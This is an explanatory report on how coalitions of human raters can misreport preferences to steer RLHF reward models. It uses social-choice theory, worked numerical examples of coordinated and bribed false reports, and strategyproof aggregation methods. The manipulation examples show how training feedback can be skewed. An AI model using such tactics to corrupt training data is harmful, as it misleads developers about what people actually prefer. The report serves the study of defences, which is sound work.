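# Detecting collusive misreporting in human feedback for AI training

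## What is collusive misreporting, and how do raters' answers become a training signal?

Collusive misreporting is an agreement among some of the people who judge an AI model's outputs to give false answers, so that the combined result is the one the group wants. Developers train AI models partly on these judgements, which gives people a reason to manipulate the combined result. In this report, "rater" covers the people the literature calls annotators, labelers, evaluators or crowd workers. The answer a rater submits is called a report because it may differ from what the rater believes. Raters who choose their reports jointly form a coalition, and the list of all raters' reports is the profile.

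### From comparisons to a trained model

Raters' judgements enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps. First, raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer (in some versions they rank or score a larger batch). The developer then fits a reward model, typically a neural network that gives each output a single score, so that the scores predict the raters' picks. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the AI model until it produces outputs that score highly. Raters never see most of the outputs that the reward model scores, so a bias in their picks can spread well beyond the prompts where it arose.

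Many raters' answers can become one signal at two points. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes an explicit step before fitting, in which several raters judge the same outputs and the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority. The developer can instead feed every comparison into the fit as a separate data point. The fitting procedure then combines the answers, which is easy to overlook.

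*Preference labels* can come from people, but also from other AI systems or from programs that check whether a task succeeded, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning. People are still involved, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 mentions workers on outside data platforms who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

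### The Bradley–Terry model and the hidden vote

To turn picks into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each option $i$ has a reward $r_i$, and the chance that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

Two options with equal rewards each get half the picks. An option whose reward is higher by 1 gets about 73% of the picks, and one whose reward is higher by 2 gets about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward changes none of the probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the fit as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable.

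The formula assumes that one reward per option stands behind all the picks and that raters differ only by noise, but real raters want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when every pair of options turns up equally often, the fitted rewards put the options in the same order as the Borda count. The Borda count is an old voting rule that gives an option one point for every option below it on each ballot. Nobody chose this rule for RLHF, which gets it as a consequence of using the formula.

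The reasoning is short enough to follow in full. At the best fit, nudging any one reward up or down cannot improve the match with the data. Working out that condition for an option $a$ gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of picks that went to $a$ over $c$, and $\sigma(x) = e^x/(1+e^x)$ turns a reward gap into a predicted share. So the fitted model reproduces each option's total of wins, though not necessarily the result of each contest. Now suppose that $a$ won more often than $b$ overall and yet got no higher a reward. The model would then predict that $a$ does no better than $b$ against any third option, and no better than even against $b$ itself. Its predicted total for $a$ could not exceed its total for $b$. But predicted totals equal real totals, and the real total for $a$ is larger, so the supposition fails. On a single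 ballot an option wins exactly as many head-to-head contests as there are options below it, and that number is its Borda score. The argument also survives the small penalty on large rewards that Siththaranjan and colleagues add to guarantee a unique solution.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a separate reward for each option, conditions that real systems don't fully meet. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a short list of candidates, whereas language models have a vast space of related outputs and change while the developer collects data. In a small simulation, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned rewards followed the Borda count closely and departed from average utility. Their options were points between 0 and 1, and a hidden coin toss decided whether the options from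 0.8 upwards were worth double or nothing. It seems fair to treat Borda as exact for an idealized example and as a guide to direction for a production system.

Under Borda, the lower places in a ranking also count, so a rater who already has a favourite in first place can still hurt the favourite's main rival by dishonestly ranking it lower.

### A worked example with 100 raters

Suppose that 100 raters each rank three response styles a chatbot could adopt. Forty rank them ABC (A best, then B, then C), 38 rank them BAC and 22 rank them CAB. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, A wins with 140 points, 80 from the first group, 38 from the second and 22 from the third. B gets 116 and C gets 44.

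Now 25 of the 38 raters whose true ranking is BAC agree to report BCA. They still put B first, but pretend to prefer C, their least favorite option, to A.

| | Honest reports | 25 false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score of A | 140 | 115 |
| Borda score of B | 116 | 116 |
| Borda score of C | 44 | 69 |
| A against B | 62–38 | 62–38 |
| B against C | 78–22 | 78–22 |
| A against C | 78–22 | 53–47 |
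| Fitted reward of A | 1.455 | 0.634 |
| Fitted reward of B | 1.094 | 0.648 |
| Fitted reward of C (fixed at zero) | 0 | 0 |

Each liar takes one point from A and gives it to C, while B's score stays at 116. One rater acting alone would only lower A from 140 to 139, so the lie needs a coalition to work. With 24 liars, A and B would tie at 116, and the result would depend on how the developer breaks ties. With 25, B wins by one point. The coalition doesn't risk electing C, the option it likes least, because even if all 38 joined in, C would reach only 82 points.

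The lie changes only the pair count for A against C. The counts for B against C and for A against B, the contest the coalition cares about, stay the same. A still beats both rivals head to head, 62–38 and 53–47, yet it loses overall. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other one head to head a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists the failure to elect it among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda. This failure can also occur when every ballot is honest, so a Condorcet winner's defeat doesn't prove fraud.

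The last rows of the table come from fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the pair counts. After the lie, B "wins" by only 0.014, which corresponds to a predicted split of about 50.3 to 49.7. A training procedure that simply maximised reward would choose B every time. One that also keeps the trained model close to where it started would hardly distinguish the two. In that setting, the coalition's main effect is to remove the lead of 0.36 that A has when raters answer honestly.

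### What counts as a lie, and what only resembles one

A definition of misreporting has to allow for honest mistakes, and the one in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does. Each rater has a true reward function, and an honest rater's picks are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model based on that function. A misreporting rater's picks are drawn using a different reward function, which the rater has chosen for its effect on the trained model. An honest rater will sometimes pick the output he or she likes less, but this counts as noise because misreporting is defined by the distribution the picks are drawn from, not by any single pick. The definition covers one rater at a time, but it extends naturally to a coalition whose members choose their substitute reward functions together.

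It also assumes that the developer asked for the rater's own preference, which is not always true. Coyne separates three jobs that raters may be doing. They may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for; giving evidence about some fact, including facts about what the community thinks; or using their own authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. What counts as a false report depends on the job. A rater who votes by personal taste is doing what was asked if they were chosen as a representative, but is answering the wrong question, however sincerely, if they were hired to apply company policy.

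Coyne compares raters in the third role to a "mini-legislature", which complicates any definition of collusion, because legislators agree beforehand how to vote and few people call that cheating. If raters hold authority, the fault in the worked example is that 25 people said they preferred C to A when they did not. Talking to each other first was not obviously wrong. Collusive misreporting combines falsehood, agreement and purpose, and four innocent things share some of its traces.

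Random error is the easiest to distinguish from collusion because independent mistakes don't push the result toward a chosen option. If every rater in the example flipped one pick in ten by accident, A's expected lead over B would shrink from 62–38 to about 60–40, and the expected Borda scores would move closer together, to roughly 132, 113 and 55, but the order would stay the same.

Low effort is harder to tell apart from collusion, because careless raters are often careless in the same way. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, draws on sixty years of survey research showing that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is in front of them. In two feedback datasets, the paper found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most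 inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Raters can therefore shift the combined result substantially without coordinating. The paper proposes finding inconsistent raters by repeating or rewording questions, since genuine preferences tend to stay the same in both cases. This would catch careless raters, but a colluder who follows a fixed script would probably pass, so removing every inconsistent rater could raise the coalition's share of the remaining data.

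Honest raters in a minority disagree with the majority consistently, as a coalition does. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, while the few who need it want to, and both groups report their preferences truthfully. A detector that treated distance from the majority as suspicious would flag the poorer students. People can also differ because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and both will answer consistently over time.

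Differences in instructions produce the same kind of measurable effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which one set of comparisons rewarded helpfulness and another harmlessness. They trained a model that estimates a spread of rewards for each output, and computed how much of the variation in reward the outputs themselves could explain. For one version of the model, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. A method like this can detect that an unrecorded factor divides the raters, which in this case was their instructions rather than lying.

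Innocent copying most closely resembles collusive misreporting. Two raters who rely on the same example in the guidelines, look at each other's answers or ask the same chatbot will give matching answers, and the match may be too close to be chance. Their reports may even be false, in that neither rater holds the view submitted. Unlike colluders, they have no shared intention to move the result, but the data doesn't record raters' intentions.

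### What a detector can see

How far one can get in telling these cases apart depends on how much of the profile survives, and there are three levels.

At the lowest level, a detector has only the aggregate outcome, which may be the winner, a ranking or a fitted reward model. In the example, that is the order B, A, C with rewards of 0.648, 0.634 and 0. These numbers aren't strange, since plenty of honest groups would produce them.

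The next level is totals, meaning counts or score distributions without the raters' identities. Some totals are more detailed than others. Pair counts show that raters preferred A to B by 62–38, B to C by 78–22 and A to C by 53–47. Counts of whole rankings show 40 raters with ABC, 13 with BAC, 25 with BCA and 22 with CAB. These counts group the false reports together, as the 25 that rank B first and A last, but people could honestly hold that opinion. Judging whether the group is suspicious requires a reference, which is the distribution of reports to expect if nobody colludes.

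At the top level, every report carries a label identifying the rater who gave it. With one question per rater, the labels add little, because they only identify which 25 people reported BCA. They become more useful over many prompts, where they can show whether the same 25 people keep giving matching reports.

Reward-model training ordinarily works below this top level. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for information that affects the answers but never reaches the model. Their standard example is the rater's identity, which is missing because the developer pools the data anonymously. The developer may still have the identities in its own files, since a company that pays people by the task presumably knows who did which task. An outside auditor with a published dataset or a finished model may well not know. The same manipulation can therefore fall at different levels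 for different observers.

### Who would want to collude

Borda rewards the lie in the example, but every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives someone a reason to misreport. Whether raters act on it depends on who they are and what they want. The motives below are inferred from who stands to gain, not drawn from known conspiracies.

Raters may collude to protect their income. Conitzer and colleagues list the marketplaces and contractors through which developers have recruited raters, including Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. People recruited this way may have no stake in how a chatbot talks, but they do have a stake in getting paid and keeping access to the work. Some developers check raters by how well they agree with one another, and Coyne asks whether raters who give too many unexpected answers should be removed from the pool. When developers judge raters by agreement, a group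 that settles on a common answer can shift the consensus it is judged against. Any resulting change in the AI model is a side effect of the raters' effort to keep their jobs.

Other raters may care about the model itself. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of labelers who misreport to strengthen biases and narratives that suit their views. Even a single rater can shift the result this way. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the score he or she thinks is right. A political campaign, a firm that wants its products recommended or a state with a message to spread has the same interest on a larger scale, and can organise people to pursue it. One person with 25 accounts can also act as 25 raters. Social choice theorists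 call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part several times.

An outside group can also pay raters who honestly disagree with it, an option the raters in the example lacked. A rater whose honest ranking is BAC can cut A's lead over B by only one point, because B is already on top. A bribed rater whose honest ranking is ABC but who reports BCA takes two points from A and gives one to B, cutting the lead by three. Nine such raters are enough to put B ahead, 125 to 122, whereas 25 sincere supporters of B were needed. Bribery is easier to detect, though, because it also shifts the count between A and B, from 62–38 to 53–47.

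Model developers can also have motives to arrange false reports. Raters help evaluate models as well as train them, and where public votes rank competing models, a developer gains from votes for its own model and against a rival's, whatever the voters thought of the answers. A developer could in principle also try to place raters in the pool that trains a competitor's model, although it would have to guess which false reports would do damage. The motive for misreporting within a company is less clear. On Coyne's first account of the raters' job, designers may overrule raters whenever they like, so a team that wants a certain result doesn't need false reports unless it has promised to let the raters' verdict stand, or wants others to believe that it has.

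## Can feedback be combined so that lying never pays?

In general, any way of combining feedback will sometimes reward lying, unless one rater decides everything. Voting theorists proved this for elections in the 1970s, and the proof also applies to human feedback. Some methods avoid this problem, but each assumes something about what raters want, and most protect the result from a single liar but not from a group lying together.

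### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A combining rule is strategyproof if no single rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that ordinary voting rules lack this property, and Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved it. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each rater and pick one winner without using chance. If raters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular rater's top choice always wins.

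With only two options the theorem doesn't apply, and majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the option a rater likes less can only help that option.

The proof is easiest to follow with two raters, Ann and Ben, and the idea of a menu. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea, which goes back to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg (1990). When Ben's report is fixed, Ann's menu is the set of winners she can produce by varying her own report. A strategyproof rule must always give Ann her favorite item on that menu, because otherwise she would submit a different report to get it. The theorem's other conditions imply that an option both raters rank first must also win.

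If Ben ranks A first, A is on Ann's menu, because she could rank it first too. The rest of her menu can't depend on how Ben orders the other options. If it did, Ann could get some option X under one of his rankings but not under another. If she ranked X first and A second, she would get X under the first ranking and A under the second, so Ben could secure his favourite by reporting the second when the first was true.

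Suppose the menu contains B but not C. It stays the same when Ben's true ranking is A, C, B. If Ann ranks C first and B second, she gets B. Ben prefers C to B and could have had C by ranking it first, as Ann did, so he has a reason to lie. He has no such reason only if the menu contains A alone, in which case he decides the outcome, or every option, in which case Ann does.

Which of them decides can't depend on the rankings they report either. Suppose Ben got his way when he ranked A first but not when he ranked B first. If his true ranking was B, A, C and Ann wanted C, he would claim to rank A first, to get A instead of C. One of the two is therefore a dictator, and induction extends the result to any number of raters. The argument needs a third option, and the result doesn't hold with only two.

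The theorem guarantees that some voter can gain by lying in at least one profile, but such profiles may be rare. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find such lies, notes that a rule can fail to be strategyproof even when a given voter in a given profile has nothing to gain by lying. In the earlier 100-rater example, no rater acting alone could gain by lying.

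### Rules that use chance

Most chatbots sample their answers with some randomness, so a rule that sets probabilities may describe them better than one that picks a single winner. Such a rule is strategyproof if no rater can raise their expected satisfaction by lying. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof rule of this kind is equivalent to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single rater's ranking or can choose only between two fixed options.

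People often shorten this to "dictatorial or restricted to two options", which is slightly too strong. A rule can depend on one rater alone without always choosing that rater's favourite, for example by tossing a coin between their top two choices. If an option that everyone ranks first must also be certain to win, the only remaining possibility is random dictatorship, which draws a rater by lot and chooses that rater's top option.

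Random dictatorship leaves too much to luck in a single election. It makes more sense for a chatbot, which answers so many questions that each rater's preferences are represented in proportion. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary pooled RLHF behaves like random dictatorship under ideal conditions. In their model, each question is a choice between two outputs, and raters' preferences are weighted sums of known features. The model also assumes that raters never pick the wrong output by accident, that each rater has the same weight on every question, and that the training questions match the ones users later ask. Under these conditions, the trained model has the same average effect on every rater as a procedure that draws a rater at random for each question and answers as that person would.

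The apparent conflict with the finding that RLHF follows the Borda count and rewards lying comes from what the developer does with the fitted rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a model that shows outputs with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so a false pick only changes how often each output appears. If the model instead always gives the highest-reward output, an output with a slightly higher reward is shown every time, and a rater can gain by lying. The result also fails if raters sometimes pick at random, because a rater with a mild preference can gain by picking the same way every time.

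With more than two options, the developer also needs more than pair counts to run a random dictatorship, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Suppose half the raters report the ranking ABC, from best to worst, and half report CBA. Every pair count is 50–50, and A should win half the draws. If half report BAC and half CAB instead, the pair counts are the same, but A should never win.

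Random dictatorship can also be very wasteful. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss of total satisfaction has no limit. Such losses arise when a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. That pattern didn't occur in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and the loss stayed limited.

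### When raters act together

A rule is group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that all its members gain. Some theorists use a stricter definition that also rules out lies that help one member and leave the rest no worse off. A single rater is a coalition of one, so every group-strategyproof rule is strategyproof. The converse fails because raters can gain from each other's lies even when none of them could gain by lying alone.

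Under random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and adopts that rater's top choice, two raters can gain by lying together even when neither could gain by lying alone. Suppose that two of 100 raters disagree about A and C but both think B is nearly as good as their favourite. One values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the other values C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0. Each has a 1% chance of being drawn. If both are honest, those two chances together add 0.01 to each one's expected satisfaction. If both claim to rank B first, the same chances add 0.018.

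The bargain is fragile, though, because once one of them has promised to name B, the other does even better by going back to the truth, which brings 0.019. Under any strategyproof rule, no member of a coalition loses by being honest, whatever the rest do, so the members need trust or some way to check on each other. A coalition is easier to hold together under Borda. In the 100-rater example, any one of the 25 liars would have put B's victory at risk by going back to the truth.

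### Single-peaked preferences and the median

The main way around the theorem is to restrict the rankings that raters may hold. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025), a paper on combining people's judgements of what is acceptable, notes that some such restriction is necessary. The best-known one is to single-peaked preferences, which can arise when the possible results lie on a line, such as a score from 0 to 10. A rater with these preferences has one favourite result and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Hervé Moulin (1980) showed that the median is then strategyproof.

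Suppose five raters want an output's final score to be 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 respectively. If they report honestly, the mean is 5.4 and the median is 5. If the raters at 7 and 9 both report 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.2, which both prefer. The median stays at 5 because it depends on how many reports are above it, not how far above. The rater at 7 could move the median by reporting less than 5, but that would lower it, taking it further from 7.

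The median also resists coalitions. To push it above 5, at least one rater whose true score is 5 or lower must report a score above 5. That rater prefers 5 to any higher result, so not every member of the coalition gains. The same argument applies to pushing the median below 5. However, the median must be an actual report. With an even number of raters, averaging the middle two reports lets raters gain by lying again. If the true scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average of the middle two is 5, and the rater at 6 can raise it to exactly 6 by reporting 8.

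Moulin also described all the strategyproof rules of this type that treat raters alike and use only their favourite points. Each rule takes the median of the reports and some values that the designer fixes beforehand. Adding several zeros, for example, makes high scores harder to reach. *The Limits of Tolerance* extends the idea to raters who report a range instead of a point. One use it gives is judging whether a language model's output falls within acceptable limits. For ranges, a strategyproof rule that treats raters alike must combine the lower ends separately from the upper ends, and must combine each set much as Moulin's rules combine points.

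None of this limits what a majority can do. If three of the five raters truly want a score of 10, the median is 10 and nobody has lied. The proof also doesn't cover a rater who takes a bribe, since that person no longer cares only about the score.

In Moulin's theorem, a truthful rater reports the result they want, whereas the developer probably asked how good the output is. A rater employed by a competitor may think an answer deserves an 8 but want it to get a 0. Reporting 0 is a lie about quality, but under the theorem it is an honest report of a peak at 0. The median gives that rater no more influence than anyone else who reports a low score, but it doesn't give them a reason to report 8.

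### How one rater can ruin the result

Chatbot outputs differ in many ways, so they can rarely be placed along a single line. Kleine Buening and colleagues study a model with several dimensions. Each of $k$ raters compares $n$ pairs of outputs that the developer chose beforehand, and the developer knows who made each comparison. An output has $d$ known features, such as its length or politeness, and a rater's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features. A rater who lies makes picks as if their weights were different. Raters care about how the trained model behaves, and the developer wants to maximise welfare, the average of their true rewards.

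Existing methods are easy to manipulate in this setting. Suppose Ann values only the first of two features and Ben values only the second. Answer A has 0.5 of each, and answer B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. A method that adds up rewards picks A, by 1 to 0.75. If Ann pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as she likes the first, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, so the method picks B and Ann's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

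The damage can be far greater than in Ann's case. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one liar destroys almost all the welfare that a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise achieve. Here is their construction with example numbers. There are eleven raters, and nobody's weights may exceed 10 in overall size. Ten raters want only accuracy and give it a weight of 1. The eleventh wants only mentions of a certain brand, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about semicolons. Answer A scores 0.9999 on accuracy and zero on the other two. Answer B scores zero on accuracy, 0.01 on brand mentions and 0.99995 on semicolons.

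With honest reports, A's total reward is 9.999 and B's is 0.01. The eleventh rater now claims to care only about semicolons, with a weight of 10. This raises B's apparent total to 9.9995, just above A's, so the method picks B. The raters' true total falls from 9.999 to 0.01, while the eleventh rater gains only 0.01.

This worst case is contrived, since it needs ten honest raters whose feelings are mild compared with the cap, but the liar's method is realistic. In the Bradley–Terry model, raters express strong feelings by choosing consistently. When two outputs differ by one unit, a rater with a weight of 1 will fairly often pick the worse one, whereas a rater with a weight of 10 almost never will. A liar can therefore exaggerate how strongly they feel just by being perfectly consistent.

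### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can remove the incentive to lie and still guarantee the best achievable welfare. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ raters loses at least $(k-1)/k$ of that welfare, even with unlimited data. With 100 raters, at most 1% remains.

The proof turns an election into a feedback problem. Each option becomes an output with its own feature. Every rater gives a reward of 1 to their top option, slightly less than 1 to their second and nearly zero to the others. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the resulting voting rule, which by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem must be either a dictatorship or limited to two options. Under a dictatorship, suppose the dictator ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The rule picks A, whose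 average reward is about $1/k$ with $k$ raters, although B's average is nearly 1. If the rule is limited to two options, welfare is close to zero when all raters share the same two favourites and neither is in that pair.

The published proof is complete only for methods that don't use chance. For methods that do, it relies on the shortened version of Gibbard's result, which replaces all rules that depend on one rater with dictatorships. It therefore overlooks the rule that tosses a coin between one rater's top two choices. In the paper's test profile, every rater has a different favourite and the same second choice, so this rule picks the shared second choice half the time, far more often than the proof allows. A profile in which each rater has many near-equal favourites ahead of the shared choice would probably restore the bound.

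### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To get past their own bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can raise or lower the model's average level of each feature independently of the others. They call the resulting set of possibilities a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. This is a strong assumption, because making a chatbot more cautious, for instance, may also make it less helpful.

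Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, starts with a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each rater's weights. It then draws a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights behind that rater's picks. For every way of choosing one set of weights from each region, it takes the median for each feature separately. In the final, "pessimistic" step, it picks the model behaviour whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

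Suppose first that the estimates are perfect. Inside the box, the best model sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. An honest rater who wants more of a feature reports a positive weight. Exaggerating that weight wouldn't change the sign of the median, and reporting a negative one could only hurt the rater. Each feature is therefore decided by a separate median vote, and no rater can gain by lying.

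Real estimates contain errors, and an error can flip a sign. The guarantee is therefore approximate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ can gain no more from lying than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the range of possible model behaviour. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the limit. Raters may still want to exaggerate in the direction of their true preferences, to keep errors from flipping a sign, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this kind of exaggeration doesn't worsen their welfare guarantee.

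If raters are honest, the method's shortfall in welfare is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithms and coverage, where $k$ is the number of raters, $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons each rater makes. With 100 raters, ten features and the constants set to 1, the second term drops below 0.1 only after each rater has made ten million comparisons. Since this is an upper limit, the method may do much better in practice.

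The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ shrinks as the group grows only if the median weight approaches the mean weight, which needn't happen when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −1, and 40% strongly like it, with a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The method then removes a feature that the raters, taken together, would benefit from keeping. As with random dictatorship, the protection against lying harms a minority with strong feelings.

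### Do the guarantees cover coalitions?

The guarantee of Kleine Buening and colleagues limits only what a single rater can gain by changing his or her own picks. It holds whatever data the other raters provide, including coordinated lies. The paper has no result about coalitions, and a small example shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to them even with perfect estimates.

Suppose the developer can set each of two features anywhere from −1 to 1. Ann cares most about raising the first and Ben about raising the second, but each mildly dislikes what the other wants. Cleo strongly dislikes both.

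| Rater | True weights | Reported weights after the deal | Reward if all are honest | Reward after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3, −1 | 3, 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Ben | −1, 3 | 3, 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Cleo | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 10 | −10 |

With honest reports, both medians are −1 and the model minimises both features. Ann and Ben then agree to support each other's feature, which raises both medians to 3, so the model maximises both features. Ann and Ben each gain 4, Cleo loses 20, and the total reward falls from 6 to −6. If Ann had lied alone, her reward would have dropped to −4.

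Legislators call this kind of vote trading logrolling. It also works against another strategyproof family of rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, in which raters settle each question by a separate vote. With only one feature, raters have nothing to trade, so the median still protects against manipulation by groups.

No method for combining training feedback seems to come with a proof that it is group-strategyproof when outputs differ in several ways. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats strategic raters as an open design problem, in which the developer has to choose incentives, sampling and the combining rule with manipulation in mind. The nearest thing to a guarantee against groups comes from Kim and colleagues, who limit how much a group can get instead of removing its reason to lie. Their groups consist of raters with the same favourite option. If a group makes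 up a share $w$ of all raters, then however its members misreport, the model may choose their favourite with probability at most

$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1,\ \gamma_1 > 0$$

A fifth of the raters can secure at most a fifth of the model's choices when $\gamma_1$ is 1, and up to 60% when it is 0.5. Reward-maximising RLHF fails this test for every permitted value of $\gamma_1$, because a group that doesn't include every rater can still make its favourite certain to win. Kim and colleagues offer a method that passes and needs only pooled pair counts. In the 100-rater example, the strictest version would have limited B to 38%, the share of raters who truly preferred it. But a limit on each group separately doesn't cover Ann and Ben's deal, because they have different favourites.

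All of these theorems compare what raters get by lying with what they would get by being honest. They don't address whether anyone else could detect the lie. Suppose a developer receives scores of 2, 4, 5, 10 and 10, and the two tens may be exaggerated or sincere. If the developer uses the median, the result is 5 either way, so it doesn't matter which they are. It does matter if the developer uses the mean, but the scores alone can't settle the question because they are the same in both cases.

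## Does the difficulty of computing a successful lie protect the result?

The difficulty of computing a successful lie rarely protects the result. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have asked whether elections could be protected from the lies that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows are possible if those lies were very hard to find. They have proved that finding a successful lie is hard in the worst case for several voting rules. But in nearly all the elections they have generated to test this, fairly simple programs quickly found a successful lie or showed that none existed.

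### The coalitional manipulation problem

In the coalitional manipulation problem, a coalition knows all the honest reports, its own size and the option it wants to win, and must determine whether its members can fill in their ballots so that this option wins. Searching a completed set of ballots for possible liars is a separate problem with its own complexity.

In the example with 100 raters, the coalition's problem is easy. All 25 liars put B first, so each only has to decide whether to put A or C second. Only the number who put C second affects the result, so the coalition can try all 26 possibilities, from 0 to 25. B wins outright only if all 25 put C second.

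As the number of options grows, trying every ranking soon becomes infeasible. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten options and about 2.4 quintillion to rank twenty, so the coalition needs a faster method.

A method is efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem belongs to the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that can be checked efficiently. Coalitional manipulation usually belongs to this class, because the solution is the liars' ballots, which can be checked by counting the votes. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and any problem at least as hard as these is NP-hard. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give efficient methods for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most researchers believe none exists.

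### Which rules are hard to manipulate?

The idea of using this hardness as a defence comes from *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989). Much of the paper shows how easily a single voter who knows all the other ballots can work out a successful lie. The voter ranks their favourite first, then fills each lower place in turn with any remaining option that can go there without beating the favourite. If no remaining option fits a place, no ballot would make the favourite win.

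To prove this, suppose the method gets stuck although a successful ballot exists. Let X be the unplaced option that the successful ballot ranks highest. That ballot ranks all the other unplaced options below X, and perhaps some placed ones too. If the method put X in the next free place, only the other unplaced options would be below it, so X would score no more than it does on the successful ballot, where it doesn't beat the favourite. The method could therefore place X, so it wasn't stuck.

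The argument works for any rule that scores each option and never raises an option's score when that option moves down a ballot. Such rules include Borda, plurality (which counts only first places) and Copeland's rule (which subtracts each option's head-to-head losses from its wins).

Bartholdi and colleagues found an exception in a tie-breaking method that chess federations use. When options tie under Copeland's rule, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Ranking the favourite first may then help a rival, because a rival that beat the favourite gets credit for the favourite's score. The greedy method no longer works, and the problem is NP-complete even for a single liar.

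That rule is obscure, but in 1991 John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses to elect its president, is also NP-hard for one liar to manipulate. STV removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, passes each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot, and repeats this until one option has a majority. Manipulation is hard because a lie can change the order of elimination. Keeping one option in for another round may remove a different one, whose ballots then go elsewhere.

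Both results depend on the number of options growing without limit. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007), in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, found that a successful manipulation can remain hard to compute with only a few options when some votes count for more than others. This would be the case if a developer gave trusted raters more influence.

A successful lie can be hard to compute under the veto rule, where each rater rejects one option and the option with the least weight against it wins. Suppose the honest raters have put 15 units of weight against C and none against A or B. Five liars with weights of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 want C to win, and ties go their way. They need at least 15 units against each of A and B and have only 30 in all, so they must split into two groups of equal weight, with 8 and 7 in one, and 6, 5 and 4 in the other. Finding such a split among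 dozens of long numbers is a classic NP-complete problem called number partitioning. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, reduces manipulation of the veto rule with three options to this problem.

If all votes count equally and there are few options, computing a successful lie is no longer hard. The coalition only has to decide how many members cast each ranking, as in the 26 divisions above.

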